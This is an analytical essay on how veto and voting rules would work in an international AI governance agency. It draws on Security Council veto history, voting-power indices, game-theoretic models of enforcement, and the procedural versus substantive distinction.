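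The same veto thus blocks restrictions if training is allowed by default, and approvals if it is forbidden by default. A government that worries mainly about foreign interference will prefer to allow training unless the agency stops it. One that worries mainly about what its rival is building may prefer to forbid training unless the agency approves it, if it can accept the same rule for itself. A single treaty can use both defaults. Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs without approval and require joint approval for medium-sized ones.

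A veto can even work against the state it was meant to protect, depending on what happens when the council makes no decision. Suppose an AI agency copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and also gave the United States and China vetoes over the council's decisions. China could not use its veto to keep inspectors out of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could veto a motion to stop the inspection.

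A default can also change while the text of the rule stays the same. Governments care about the capability that a training limit permits, and a fixed limit permits more each year. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a limit locked at 10²⁶ would, after a little over two years, permit what 10²⁷ had permitted at the start.

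In the example with two vetoes, deadlock would therefore slowly give the United States the looser limit it had wanted, and China could not use its veto to stop this. After those two years, the limit would be too loose even for the United States, and both governments would want to tighten it. A third veto holder that wanted 10²⁸ would delay general agreement to tighten by about two more years, to more than four years in total, which is a long time in AI development.

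### Counting voting power

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how much formal power a voting rule gives each member. If the members of a council vote yes one after another in a random order, the pivotal member is the one whose vote gives the proposal enough support to pass. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

Under the Security Council's rule of nine votes including all five permanent members, an elected member is pivotal only if it stands ninth and all five permanent members are among the first eight. There are 3,003 ways to place five permanent members in a line of fifteen, and 56 of them put all five in the first eight places. The chance that one of the ten elected members is pivotal is therefore 56/3,003, or about 0.0186. They share this equally, so each has an index of about 0.0019. The permanent members share the remaining 0.9814, which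 gives each about 0.196, or 105 times as much as an elected member.

The Council's enlargement in 1965 did little to change this. The elected members' combined share of power rose from 1.3% to about 1.9%, but their number grew from six to ten, so each had slightly less power than before. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* puts the ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's at about 91 before the enlargement and about 105 after.

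The Security Council could get exactly the same results from weighted votes. Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* gives each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with a threshold of 39 out of 45. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. Smaller countries might find weighted votes easier to accept than an open veto.

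The same method gives the following figures for councils that an AI agency might adopt.

| Council | Index of each veto holder | Index of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, both with vetoes | 0.5 | No other members |
| 15 members, nine votes needed, two vetoes | 0.367 | 0.021 |
| 15 members, nine votes needed, five vetoes | 0.196 | 0.0019 |
| 15 members, simple majority, no vetoes | No veto holders | 0.067 |

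A veto is worth less to its holder when more states have one. Cutting the vetoes from five to two would almost double the power of the United States and China, and it would give each ordinary member eleven times as much power as an elected member of the Security Council has. Smaller countries might accept two vetoes for this reason, though Britain, France and Russia would be worse off.

The index has serious limits. It shows how the power to decide is divided, but not how often the council will decide anything. Two members with an index of 0.5 each could be deadlocked for ten years. The index also leaves out abstentions and assumes that every order of voting is equally likely, as if Russia were as likely as Britain to side with the United States. Godfrey, of the WinSet Group, calculates an alternative, the Shapley–Owen value, which accounts for members' policy positions. It is higher for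 members whose views often decide where a compromise falls. Calculating it for an AI agency would require guessing how governments will vote on technology that doesn't yet exist.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A member state has to carry out even the decisions it voted against, but no police force can make the United States or China do so. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule serves members best under those conditions. In their model, governments vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if every member takes part, and no government knows which side of future questions it will be on.

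In an example with two countries, joint action brings each a benefit of 1 and costs a willing government 0.5 or a reluctant one 1.2. When only one is willing, acting together gives it a net gain of 0.5 and the other a net loss of 0.2, for a total gain of 0.3. Over many decisions, both would do better if they promised to act whenever either wanted to. But each time a government is reluctant, it can avoid the 0.2 loss by breaking the promise.

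Suppose each government is willing half the time, independently of the other. The promise is then worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each, compared with 0.125 if they act only when both are willing. If a broken promise ends all cooperation, a reluctant government that breaks it saves 0.2 now and loses an average of 0.2 in every later round. It will keep the promise if it values each round at least half as much as the one before, because the later rounds together then count for at least as much as the present one. If it values later rounds less than that, the promise is worthless and unanimity is the best available rule. Unanimity needs no enforcement because it never requires a government to act against its will.

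Maggi and Morelli prove that this holds generally. If governments care enough about the future, the best rule is whichever majority would be ideal with perfect enforcement. Otherwise, the best rule is unanimity, and a threshold between the two is never best. Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters means fewer governments are outvoted, but each outvoted government has just as much reason to defect. China might therefore join an AI agency because it has a high voting threshold, but still disobey when it loses a vote.

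In this model, how much a government values the future depends on its patience, how often the organisation takes decisions, and how likely the government is to remain in it. A government that expected AI to give the winner of the race a permanent advantage would have little reason to give up that advantage for later cooperation. Any voting rule other than unanimity would then be hard to sustain for training limits.

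The same organisation can still use majority voting for other matters. Maggi and Morelli show that, when governments care moderately about the future, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority rule on low-stakes ones. Higher stakes make defection more tempting, but the future cooperation that a government would lose by defecting stays the same. Majority rule is also easier to sustain if members usually agree or can compensate those who lose a vote. The United States and China seldom agree about AI governance, but they could compensate each other, for example with access to chips.

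The assumption that joint action fails unless everyone takes part fits a limit on training, since restraint by one leading developer achieves much less if the other carries on. It fits incident reporting less well, because reports from thirty countries are useful even if a thirty-first refuses. For cases like this, Maggi and Morelli find that when decisions cannot be enforced, the best rule lets a large enough group of willing members go ahead alone. Members would then not need a veto, because none would have to take part.

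Maggi and Morelli's model treats all members as equals. The United States and China are not like other members, and they already know a good deal about which decisions would hurt them. Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best rule for unequal members would sometimes give vetoes only to the powerful ones, who lose less if the organisation breaks up and are therefore harder to punish.

Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, extends the model to unequal countries and finds that, under some conditions, the best enforceable rule resembles the Security Council. Under this rule, a few founders share power with a changing group of other states, and the rest still find membership worthwhile. This is weaker support for vetoes than it sounds, because Caro-Burnett chose the conditions to resemble the founding of the United Nations and gave no weight to the welfare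 of countries other than the founders. The result shows how such a council could serve its founders, but not that it is best for everyone.

### Acting outside the agency

A state blocked by another government's veto may still be able to act alone. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses game theory to show how this possibility changes what a council agrees on. A superpower that can act by itself or with an ally can obtain agreements that other members would otherwise have vetoed, though usually not the ones it most wants.

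Suppose the United States wants ten inspections a year in China, China would prefer one, and there are now none. China will accept at most two, because two is as far from its preference as none. Now suppose the United States threatened to answer a veto with sanctions that China disliked as much as six inspections. China could still use its veto, but it would prefer any number below six because the default outcome would now be sanctions. If sanctions also hurt the United States, so that it considered them no better than four inspections, the two governments could agree on five.

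China has to believe the United States' threat of sanctions. If China thought the United States was bluffing, it would veto five inspections, and the United States might then impose sanctions that left both worse off. Voeten finds that this kind of uncertainty can lead to unilateral action.

A veto is less valuable against a strong opponent, which can act outside the agency, than against a weak one. China's veto would protect it well against a proposal from Brazil, which could do little by itself, but less well against one from the United States. An American veto would likewise protect less against China as China's ability to retaliate grows. An agency with two vetoes would still be useful to both countries if it let them settle disputes on terms that neither could get as easily by acting alone.

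### How well the theory holds up

Tsebelis's basic claim, that requiring more people's consent can't make a change easier, is almost a matter of logic. Using it to explain or predict real decisions is harder. Ganghof identifies three recurring problems: deciding who really has a veto, finding out what they want, and knowing whether different veto players behave alike.

Researchers can get round the first two problems too easily. They cannot observe governments' preferences directly, so they often infer them from the decisions they are trying to explain. Ganghof cites Giuliano Bonoli's study of pensions as an example. When the British government, which should have faced no other veto player, made concessions on its reform, Bonoli divided the government into several players, and the theory fitted again.

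Tests on national politics have produced mixed results. Ellen Immergut found that vetoes helped interest groups block health reforms in France and Switzerland. Bonoli found that pension reforms passed in every country he studied, although governments with more vetoes to overcome made more concessions. Joel Hellman even found that former communist countries with more parties in government carried out more economic reform. Statistical studies have not settled the question, because they count anywhere from two to ten types of veto player. Ganghof warns that with so many measures to choose from, one is likely to fit almost any result.

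For an AI agency, the most important criticism of Tsebelis is that he leaves out bargaining across issues, because he assumes that veto players care equally about each issue and can't compensate one another. Suppose a package of inspections would benefit the United States by 3 units and harm China by 2, while an easing of chip controls would benefit China by 3 and harm the United States by 2. If the two came up separately, each government would veto the one that harmed it. Adopted together, they would leave each government 1 unit better off, so neither would use its veto. An agency that could deal with chips and inspections in one agreement would therefore be less prone to deadlock than one confined to inspections, even if its members held the same vetoes.

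## What eighty years of Security Council vetoes show

Tsebelis's theory implies that a council with five veto holders will change little when they disagree. The Security Council has had five veto holders since 1946, longer than any comparable body. It has been deadlocked for years over some wars, but it still adopts dozens of resolutions each year.

### How many vetoes there have been

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, against a draft on the withdrawal of British and French troops from Syria and Lebanon. Russia cast the latest on 30 October 2026, over Western Sahara. Between those dates the permanent members blocked 267 proposals, counting each draft resolution or amendment once. They cast at least 323 negative votes in doing so, because two or three of them often voted no together.

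The table below combines SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which runs to September 2025, with the vetoes of 2026. The second column counts proposals, and the others count each state's negative votes.

| Period | Proposals blocked | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1969 | 109 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
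| 1970–May 1990 | 86 | 11 | 69 | 27 | 14 | 2 |
| June 1990–1999 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2000–2010 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2011–October 2026 | 50 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 267 | 158 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 23 |

Two of the proposals, both on the choice of a Secretary-General, were blocked in private meetings in 1953 and 1996. They don't appear in any state's column because the official record omits who blocked them. China's total includes one veto by the government in Taiwan.

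Other totals differ because they include different votes. Some lists give Russia 164 vetoes because they also count votes against single paragraphs and the private vote of 1953. The UN's list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, omits recent vetoes of amendments, including two that Russia cast over Ukraine in February 2025.

### Why the main user of the veto changed

For its first two decades, the Council had a reliable pro-Western majority. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970 because it could defeat resolutions it disliked without them, while the Soviet Union cast 93% of the total.

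About half of those Soviet vetoes (51) blocked applications for UN membership, according to SCProcedure's *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025). The Soviet Union was mostly retaliating against what it saw as an unfair Western effort to exclude its Eastern European allies. Western governments could keep applicants out without a veto by denying them the seven votes they needed. Repeated applications also inflated the Soviet total, with six vetoes against Italy alone.

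The two sides eventually traded admissions. In December 1955 the Council considered 18 applicants together. When Taiwan's government vetoed Mongolia, the Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the others on the same day. The next day the UN admitted 16 countries from both camps, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. Tsebelis's theory omits this sort of bargain across issues.

Decolonisation then brought dozens of new states into the UN and ended the Western majority. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970, alongside Britain, over Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority had seized independence. Many of its later vetoes protected Israel, and others, often cast with Britain and France, protected South Africa.

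Those vetoes limited the Council's action on South Africa but did not stop it. On 31 October 1977 the three Western powers blocked three draft resolutions. Four days later the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo (Security Council Report, *Living with the Veto*, 2026).

A government's veto count depends heavily on how many allies it has on the Council. If American allies dominated an AI agency's council, China might veto constantly while the United States never needed to, even if both were equally determined to get their way.

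No permanent member cast a veto between 31 May 1990 and 11 May 1993, the longest gap in the Council's history. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the new Russian government wanted Western help. The Council authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 1993 it adopted 93 resolutions, compared with about 15 a year during the Cold War. Its voting rule had not changed, but relations among the five permanent members had improved.

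Deadlock returned with Syria's civil war. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and it vetoed four drafts and two amendments on Ukraine between 2014 and 2025. On the Gaza war, the United States vetoed six drafts and an amendment between October 2023 and September 2025, while Russia and China vetoed two American drafts. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. In 2026, Russia and China vetoed two drafts concerning Iran, and then Russia alone vetoed the draft on Western Sahara.

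Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989. They have still used the threat of one.

### What the count misses

A government that expects a veto may never ask for a vote. In March 2003 France said it would vote against a draft authorising the invasion of Iraq. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew the draft, and the invasion went ahead anyway. Because there was no vote, the list of vetoes omits this episode. The draft may also have lacked the necessary nine votes, so it is hard to say how much the French threat mattered.

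The threat of a veto can also change what reaches a vote. In April 2026, objections from France, Russia and China repeatedly delayed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and its sponsors removed the authorisation to use force, according to The Jordan Times' *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*. Russia and China vetoed the weaker version anyway. The veto count includes their votes but not France's objections, which helped weaken the draft.

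Some subjects rarely reach a vote. According to the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate told the General Assembly that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on the country.

A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. SCProcedure's *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2025) lists 31 drafts that fell short of nine votes. In October 2026, after Russia cast a veto, a Russian draft on Western Sahara also fell short, with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States didn't have to use its veto.

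The count can also exaggerate obstruction. A joint veto by Russia and China adds two to the count but blocks only one draft. Part of the increase since 2010 may come from governments that propose drafts they expect to be vetoed. SCProcedure suggests that some members have become less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public. They may force a vote because a 14 to 1 result embarrasses the country that blocked the draft.

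### What the Council still adopts

Between 2016 and 2025 the Council adopted 552 resolutions, while vetoes blocked 39 proposals.

| Year | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 77 | 2 |
| 2017 | 61 | 6 |
| 2018 | 54 | 3 |
| 2019 | 52 | 3 |
| 2020 | 57 | 3 |
| 2021 | 57 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 6 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 |

The figure for 2024 comes from Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Slovenia was an elected member in 2024 and 2025, and buildingtrust.si's *Highlights of Slovenia’s activities in the UN Security Council in December 2025* counts 90 resolutions over that term. Subtracting the 2024 figure leaves 44 for 2025. In 2026, vetoes blocked three drafts by the end of October.

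The Council's annual output of resolutions has fallen by more than 40% since 2016, but the number of vetoes alone does not explain the decline. Vetoes and resolutions both fell in 2025. Security Council Report attributed the slow first half of that year partly to members waiting to see what the new US administration would do.

The number of resolutions is also a poor measure of success. Many renew a peacekeeping mission or a set of sanctions for another year. Security Council Report judged in its *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) that the 2025 resolution on Ukraine had little effect on the war and that those on Gaza and Haiti would be hard to carry out.

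Still, most of the Council's work goes ahead without a veto. Of the 58 drafts that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 37 concerned Syria or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. An AI agency in which the United States and China each held a veto might similarly agree on dozens of testing standards and reporting rules each year, but deadlock over the few data centres that worried its members most.

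### When deadlock ends an existing mission

A veto usually preserves existing policy, but many Council mandates expire unless members renew them, so a permanent member can end an investigation it once allowed. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three drafts to extend the mandate of inspectors identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the mandate lapsed. Another Russian veto, in March 2024, ended a panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

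The experts monitoring sanctions on Iran lost their mandate in September 2026. Eleven Security Council members voted to extend it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council's legal basis for dealing with the matter had expired the year before, so it had reason to want the mandate to lapse.

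A UN mission in Western Sahara lost its mandate because the Security Council deadlocked, although both rival drafts would have extended it by at least six months. The mission had been there for 35 years to observe a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. According to Lederer, the American draft would have kept it until April 2027 and supported Moroccan sovereignty, while the Russian draft would have kept it until October 2027. Both drafts failed, and the mandate expired the next day.

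Inspectors at an AI agency would face the same risk if they needed a new mandate every year. If the treaty gave them permanent authority, no single government could end their work by vetoing a renewal.

### Going to the General Assembly

The United States devised a way round Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace. These measures can include the use of force in response to aggression. If the Assembly is not already meeting, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call such a session, and no state can veto the Council's decision because it is procedural.

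The General Assembly has held eleven emergency sessions, and the first two, in 1956, had very different results. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the attack on Egypt. The next day the Security Council called the first emergency session despite their opposition. Within about a week the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. Britain and France withdrew by the end of December.

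On 4 November 1956 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The General Assembly called on Soviet troops to leave, but they stayed. The United States had helped to force Britain out of Egypt by withholding financial support while the pound was falling, but it had no similar leverage over the Soviet Union. Russia likewise ignored the Assembly in March 2022, when it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

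The General Assembly can recommend sanctions, appoint investigators and send peacekeepers to a country that accepts them. It cannot order governments to act, and it cannot admit a new member without the Council's recommendation. The World Court confirmed in 1962 that the Assembly could organise peacekeeping and charge members for it, but could not order enforcement. The Soviet Union still refused to pay for the force in Egypt.

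Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate each veto, and it met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the one on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). An AI agency's general assembly could likewise publicise a refused inspection and recommend limits on chip sales to the country concerned, but it could not get inspectors into the building.

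### Paralysis or peace

Critics blame the veto for many of the Council's worst failures. Security Council Report concludes that careless use of the veto has led to "enormous human suffering". In Syria, Russian and Chinese vetoes in 2019 and 2020 helped cut the number of border crossings the Council authorised for UN aid from four to one. The Council kept some aid moving, but only on terms Russia would accept.

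The veto's defenders argue that it can stop the Council from ordering force against a great power or its close ally, because carrying out such an order might mean a world war. They say it also gives rivals a reason to keep talking in the same body. Security Council Report calls this purpose a "safety valve", though it criticizes how governments have used the veto.

The Soviet boycott of 1950 supports the claim that a veto helps keep rivals inside an organization. Soviet delegates had stayed away from the Council since January because the People's Republic did not hold China's seat. While they were away, the Council recommended military help for South Korea against the Soviet-backed North. They returned in August, although the dispute over China's seat was still unsettled. Their inability to use the veto while absent was probably one reason they came back.

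Korea is also the closest case to an experiment on whether vetoes prevent great-power war. With no Soviet veto, the Council backed a war against a Soviet ally. In October the General Assembly passed a resolution that the United States treated as support for advancing into North Korea, and within weeks American and Chinese troops were fighting each other.

President Truman ordered American aircraft and ships into action in Korea before the Council recommended military help for the South, and American commanders had permission to enter North Korea before the General Assembly voted. A Soviet veto would have denied the intervention UN approval, but it might not have prevented the war. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, both without the Council's authorisation, and neither Russia nor China fought to stop them.

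The absence of a third world war since 1945 does not show that vetoes prevented one either, since nuclear weapons could explain it equally well. The vetoed drafts are better evidence. If vetoes had prevented great-power wars, some of the drafts would probably have authorised force against a great power or an ally it was ready to defend. The drafts on Syria instead called for ceasefires, sanctions, aid, investigations or prosecutions. Those on Ukraine condemned Russia's actions, demanded its withdrawal or proposed a tribunal, without authorising force.

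This evidence is incomplete, because diplomats have little reason to draft a resolution for war that they know will be vetoed. Government archives could help by showing why ministers abandoned plans to use force. Fear of losing a vote would support the veto's defenders, while fear of nuclear retaliation would suggest that the veto mattered less.

The critics' case depends on whether the blocked measures would have worked. The dispute over chemical weapons in Syria gives a partial answer. After Russia and China lost the 2018 vote, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors took up the work that Russia had stopped, and they later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia objected but stayed in the Convention, and no wider war followed. The findings did not bring down the Syrian government, which lasted until December 2024.

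That case weakens the argument that great powers need a veto over investigations to keep the peace. An AI inspection would resemble the work in Syria much more than the war in Korea. But the inspectors in Syria were investigating Russia's ally, and Russia might have reacted differently if they had asked to enter one of its own military laboratories.

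## Vetoes limited to certain kinds of decision

If great powers will accept investigations they cannot stop, a treaty might give the United States and China vetoes over penalties and training limits and leave everything else to a majority vote. The UN Charter makes a roughly similar division, letting permanent members of the Security Council veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. But the Charter does not define the two classes, and the Council began arguing about the boundary within months of its first meeting.

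### Where the Charter draws the line

Article 27 of the UN Charter mentions only "procedural matters" and "all other matters", so a permanent member can veto any decision that nobody can show to be procedural. The best clue to which matters are procedural is the heading "Procedure" above Articles 28 to 32, which cover the Security Council's meetings, rules and subsidiary bodies, and participation by states outside the Council.

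At San Francisco the smaller states sent the four sponsoring powers more than twenty written questions about what the veto would cover. The four replied on 7 June 1945 with a joint statement on the Yalta formula, and France then endorsed the statement. They promised not to veto decisions about the Security Council's own rules, its president, the time and place of its meetings, the bodies it set up to assist it, or invitations to other states. They also agreed that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute.

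The great powers claimed a veto over almost everything except discussion, because of what they called a "chain of events". An investigation might lead the Council to find that a dispute endangered peace. The Council would then have to take further steps, and if those failed, it might have to order sanctions or force. Since a great power might have to fight as a result, it wanted a veto over the initial decision to investigate.

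The argument is weaker than it looks, because a permanent member that let an investigation go ahead could still veto sanctions and force later. Blocking sanctions would only be more embarrassing once investigators had documented the offence. There is also no obvious reason to start the chain at the investigation, since a discussion can lead to an investigation and the four powers had just agreed not to veto discussion.

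The four powers expected few disputes over which matters were procedural. If one arose, they said, the Council would have to settle this "preliminary question" by seven votes out of eleven, including those of all the permanent members. A permanent member could therefore use a "double veto", first against the claim that a decision was procedural and then against the decision itself. A government that used it freely could have even a motion to adjourn treated as substantive.

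The conference never wrote the statement into the Charter. *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's early votes, reports that some elected members argued that the statement bound at most the five governments that had made it.

### How the double veto worked

The Soviet Union first used it in June 1946, over a draft resolution on Franco's dictatorship in Spain. The operative part only kept Spain on the Council's list of current business, but the preamble recorded a sub-committee's opinion that the situation was likely to endanger peace. Nine members voted for the draft, and the Soviet Union and Poland, which wanted tougher measures, voted against.

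The Council's president that month, Mexico's delegate, declared the draft adopted as a procedural decision. Andrei Gromyko objected that the preamble made it substantive. The president put his ruling to a vote. Eight members supported it, but the Soviet Union and France voted against it. The president concluded that he had lost, because all five permanent members had to agree that the matter was procedural. Gromyko's vote against the draft therefore counted as a veto.

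Rudzinski (1951), in *The So-Called Double Veto*, counted four successful double vetoes by 1950, all Soviet. One, over a motion to postpone Albania's application for membership, is doubtful because only five members had voted to call the motion procedural, fewer than the seven required.

Another veto, in September 1947, stopped the Council from asking the General Assembly for recommendations on fighting along Greece's borders. The majority worked around the veto at the same meeting. The Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. So the Council took Greece off its list of matters under consideration, which needed only a procedural vote and left the Assembly free to act.

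The fourth case concerned the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. A draft resolution proposed a sub-committee to hear evidence about it. Supporters called the proposal procedural because the Charter's article on subsidiary bodies comes under "Procedure". The Soviet Union called it an investigation, and therefore the first link in the chain of events. Both sides quoted the San Francisco statement.

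On 24 May the French president of the Council, Alexandre Parodi, asked members whether the vote on the draft should be procedural. Eight said yes, two said no and one abstained. Parodi ruled that the draft was substantive because the Soviet Union had voted no. Four elected members challenged his ruling. Under the Council's rules, it stood unless seven members voted to overrule it. Six did, with two against and three abstentions. The draft then received nine votes and failed because of the Soviet veto.

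The three members that abstained on the challenge were all permanent members, and any one of them could have overturned the ruling. They then voted for the inquiry, but evidently preferred losing it to weakening a rule that also protected them.

### The General Assembly's list

The General Assembly tried to settle in advance which decisions were procedural. *The problem of voting in the Security Council* (1949), adopted on 14 April 1949 by 43 votes to 6 with two abstentions, recommended that the Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural. Some were routine, such as approving corrections to the minutes. Others were kinds of decision that the Soviet Union had vetoed, such as postponing a membership application, in Albania's case, and asking the Assembly for recommendations, in Greece's.

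The text that Lie (1949) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 25 April 1949 from the Secretary-General* was less help with Czechoslovakia. It made setting up a subsidiary body procedural but kept the veto if that body received powers that the Council could use only with the permanent members' consent. This did not settle the two sides' disagreement over whether a sub-committee that hears witnesses is conducting an investigation.

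The list was only a recommendation. The Assembly also asked the permanent members to agree on further decisions they would not veto. They met twice that October and agreed only to consult one another before important votes.

### How a president's ruling defeated it

In September 1950 the Council debated a complaint by the People's Republic of China that the United States had invaded Taiwan. Ecuador proposed inviting a representative from Beijing. The Nationalist government in Taiwan, which still held China's seat, voted against this, as did the United States and Cuba, but the proposal got the seven votes it needed.

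The Nationalist delegate argued that the invitation was substantive because the San Francisco statement exempted invitations only to states outside the Council, and China was already a member. Nine members voted to treat the matter as procedural, and only he voted against. Britain's Gladwyn Jebb, who was presiding, ruled that the matter was procedural. The Nationalist delegate called the ruling illegal and offered to ask the World Court for an opinion. Jebb treated this as a challenge to his ruling and put the challenge to a vote. No member voted for it, voted against it or abstained, so the ruling stood.

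Jebb relied on the rule that had protected the Soviet veto in 1948. The rule gives a great advantage to whichever member holds the presidency, which rotates monthly.

The United States planned to exploit this in 1959, when the government of Laos accused North Vietnam of supporting an armed rebellion. An American paper in *Laos 1959-1961* (1959), a file from the papers of Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, explains the method. The Council would appoint a sub-committee with the power to conduct "inquiries", a word the Americans preferred to "investigation". They took the wording from the resolution that had set up the sub-committee on Spain, which nobody had vetoed. If the Soviet Union tried a double veto, the Americans would ask the Council's president to rule against it.

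The Council met on 7 September. The UN Security Council's *848th Meeting* (1959) records that the Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, demanded a preliminary vote and lost it by ten to one. The president, Italy's Egidio Ortona, ruled that the draft was procedural because it set up a subsidiary body. Sobolev reminded the Council of Parodi's ruling and asked Britain and France whether they still stood by the San Francisco statement. Pierson Dixon replied that Britain did in cases where the statement applied, but that "this is not one of them". The Council then adopted the draft by ten votes to one.

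Sobolev had a point, because the sub-committees on Czechoslovakia and Laos had much the same job of collecting statements and evidence and reporting back. The Council classed the first as substantive and the second as procedural mainly because it had a different president each time.

Hammarskjöld wasn't satisfied with Ortona's reasoning either. In a note written two days later, also in *Laos 1959-1961*, he argued that whether a body is procedural depends on its tasks and the stage at which the Council creates it, not on whether it is called a sub-committee. He thought the decision on Laos was procedural because the Council had not yet put the substance of the dispute on its agenda and was only finding out whether it should. If the sub-committee went further, he wrote, it would exceed its powers. It spent about a month in Laos and could not clearly establish whether regular North Vietnamese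 troops had crossed the border.

No permanent member has used a double veto since 1959. But the Council has never formally rejected the San Francisco statement, so a government could still try to use one.

### What a procedural vote achieved in 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution demanding its withdrawal. Two days later the Council voted on calling an emergency special session of the General Assembly. PBS's *U.N. Security Council votes for emergency session on Russian invasion* (2022) points out that the two votes were identical, with eleven members in favour, Russia against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Russia's vote blocked only the first draft, because the veto applies to substantive decisions but not to procedural ones.

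Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, was in the chair because Russia held the presidency that month. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022), he complained that any attempt to get around Russia's veto undermined the Charter. A ruling from the chair would hardly have helped him, because nine members could have overturned it and eleven wanted the session. A later volume of the United Nations' *Article 27* also records a precedent from September 1960, when the Council called a session on the Congo by eight votes to two, although the Soviet Union insisted that it could veto the decision.

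The Assembly met the next day. It could have taken up the war without the Council's request, but Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) says several members wanted the political signal of a Council vote. They gained a larger audience and a record of Russia's isolation, but Russia did not withdraw.

Procedural votes also decide what the Council discusses. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists more than thirty, mostly on whether to adopt a meeting's agenda. In January 2022, the United States won a vote to hold a public meeting on Russia's troop build-up by ten votes to two. China failed five times between 2014 and 2024 to stop meetings on human rights in North Korea, though in 2015 and 2016 its opponents had exactly the nine votes they needed.

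A state with enough allies can still block a procedural decision. In March 2018 a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief got eight votes, one too few, so he spoke at an informal meeting instead. Russia has also lost such votes. When it asked for a meeting in March 2024 on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, only three members voted for it and the other twelve abstained.

### Sorting an AI agency's decisions

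An AI agency would have to divide more technical decisions into those that can be vetoed and those that cannot. The table goes through the agency's main decisions one at a time, assuming that the United States and China each hold a veto.

| Decision | What a veto protects | What it would block | Can a treaty define it tightly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | A state's companies, from tests that favour foreign rivals | Common measurements of what models can do | Yes, if failing a test has no automatic consequence |
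| Routine inspections | Secrets at declared data centres | Regular checks that states are keeping to the rules | Yes, with a list of sites and a number of visits a year |
| Challenge inspections | Military sites, and any site a rival wants to pry into | The search for hidden data centres | Mostly, though a state may dispute whether an extra visit is routine |
| Emergency limits | Training runs, from a hasty or hostile order | A fast response to a dangerous model | The length of the order, yes; what counts as an emergency, no |
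| Penalties | Trade, access to chips and reputation | Any consequence for a breach | Partly, since publishing a finding can hurt as much as a sanction |
| Budget | A state's money, from work it opposes | Salaries and inspections, whatever the treaty promises | Yes for the total; less so if members attach conditions to it |
| New members | The balance of votes, and claims such as China's to Taiwan | Wider coverage of countries that have chips | Yes for admission; less so for who represents a member |
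| Amendments | All of a state's other protections | Adapting the treaty to new technology | Yes for the text, but members can also reinterpret it |

A majority that sets standards could also end up restricting training. Suppose the agency tests whether models refuse to help with biological weapons, and a model must refuse 95% of requests before its developer may train a successor. If a majority raised the pass mark to 99.9%, it could halt training at every leading laboratory in China without voting on a training limit. China could then reasonably argue that the new pass mark was in effect a training limit. The treaty could avoid this dispute by letting a majority choose the tests and keeping any vote on the consequences of failing them separate.

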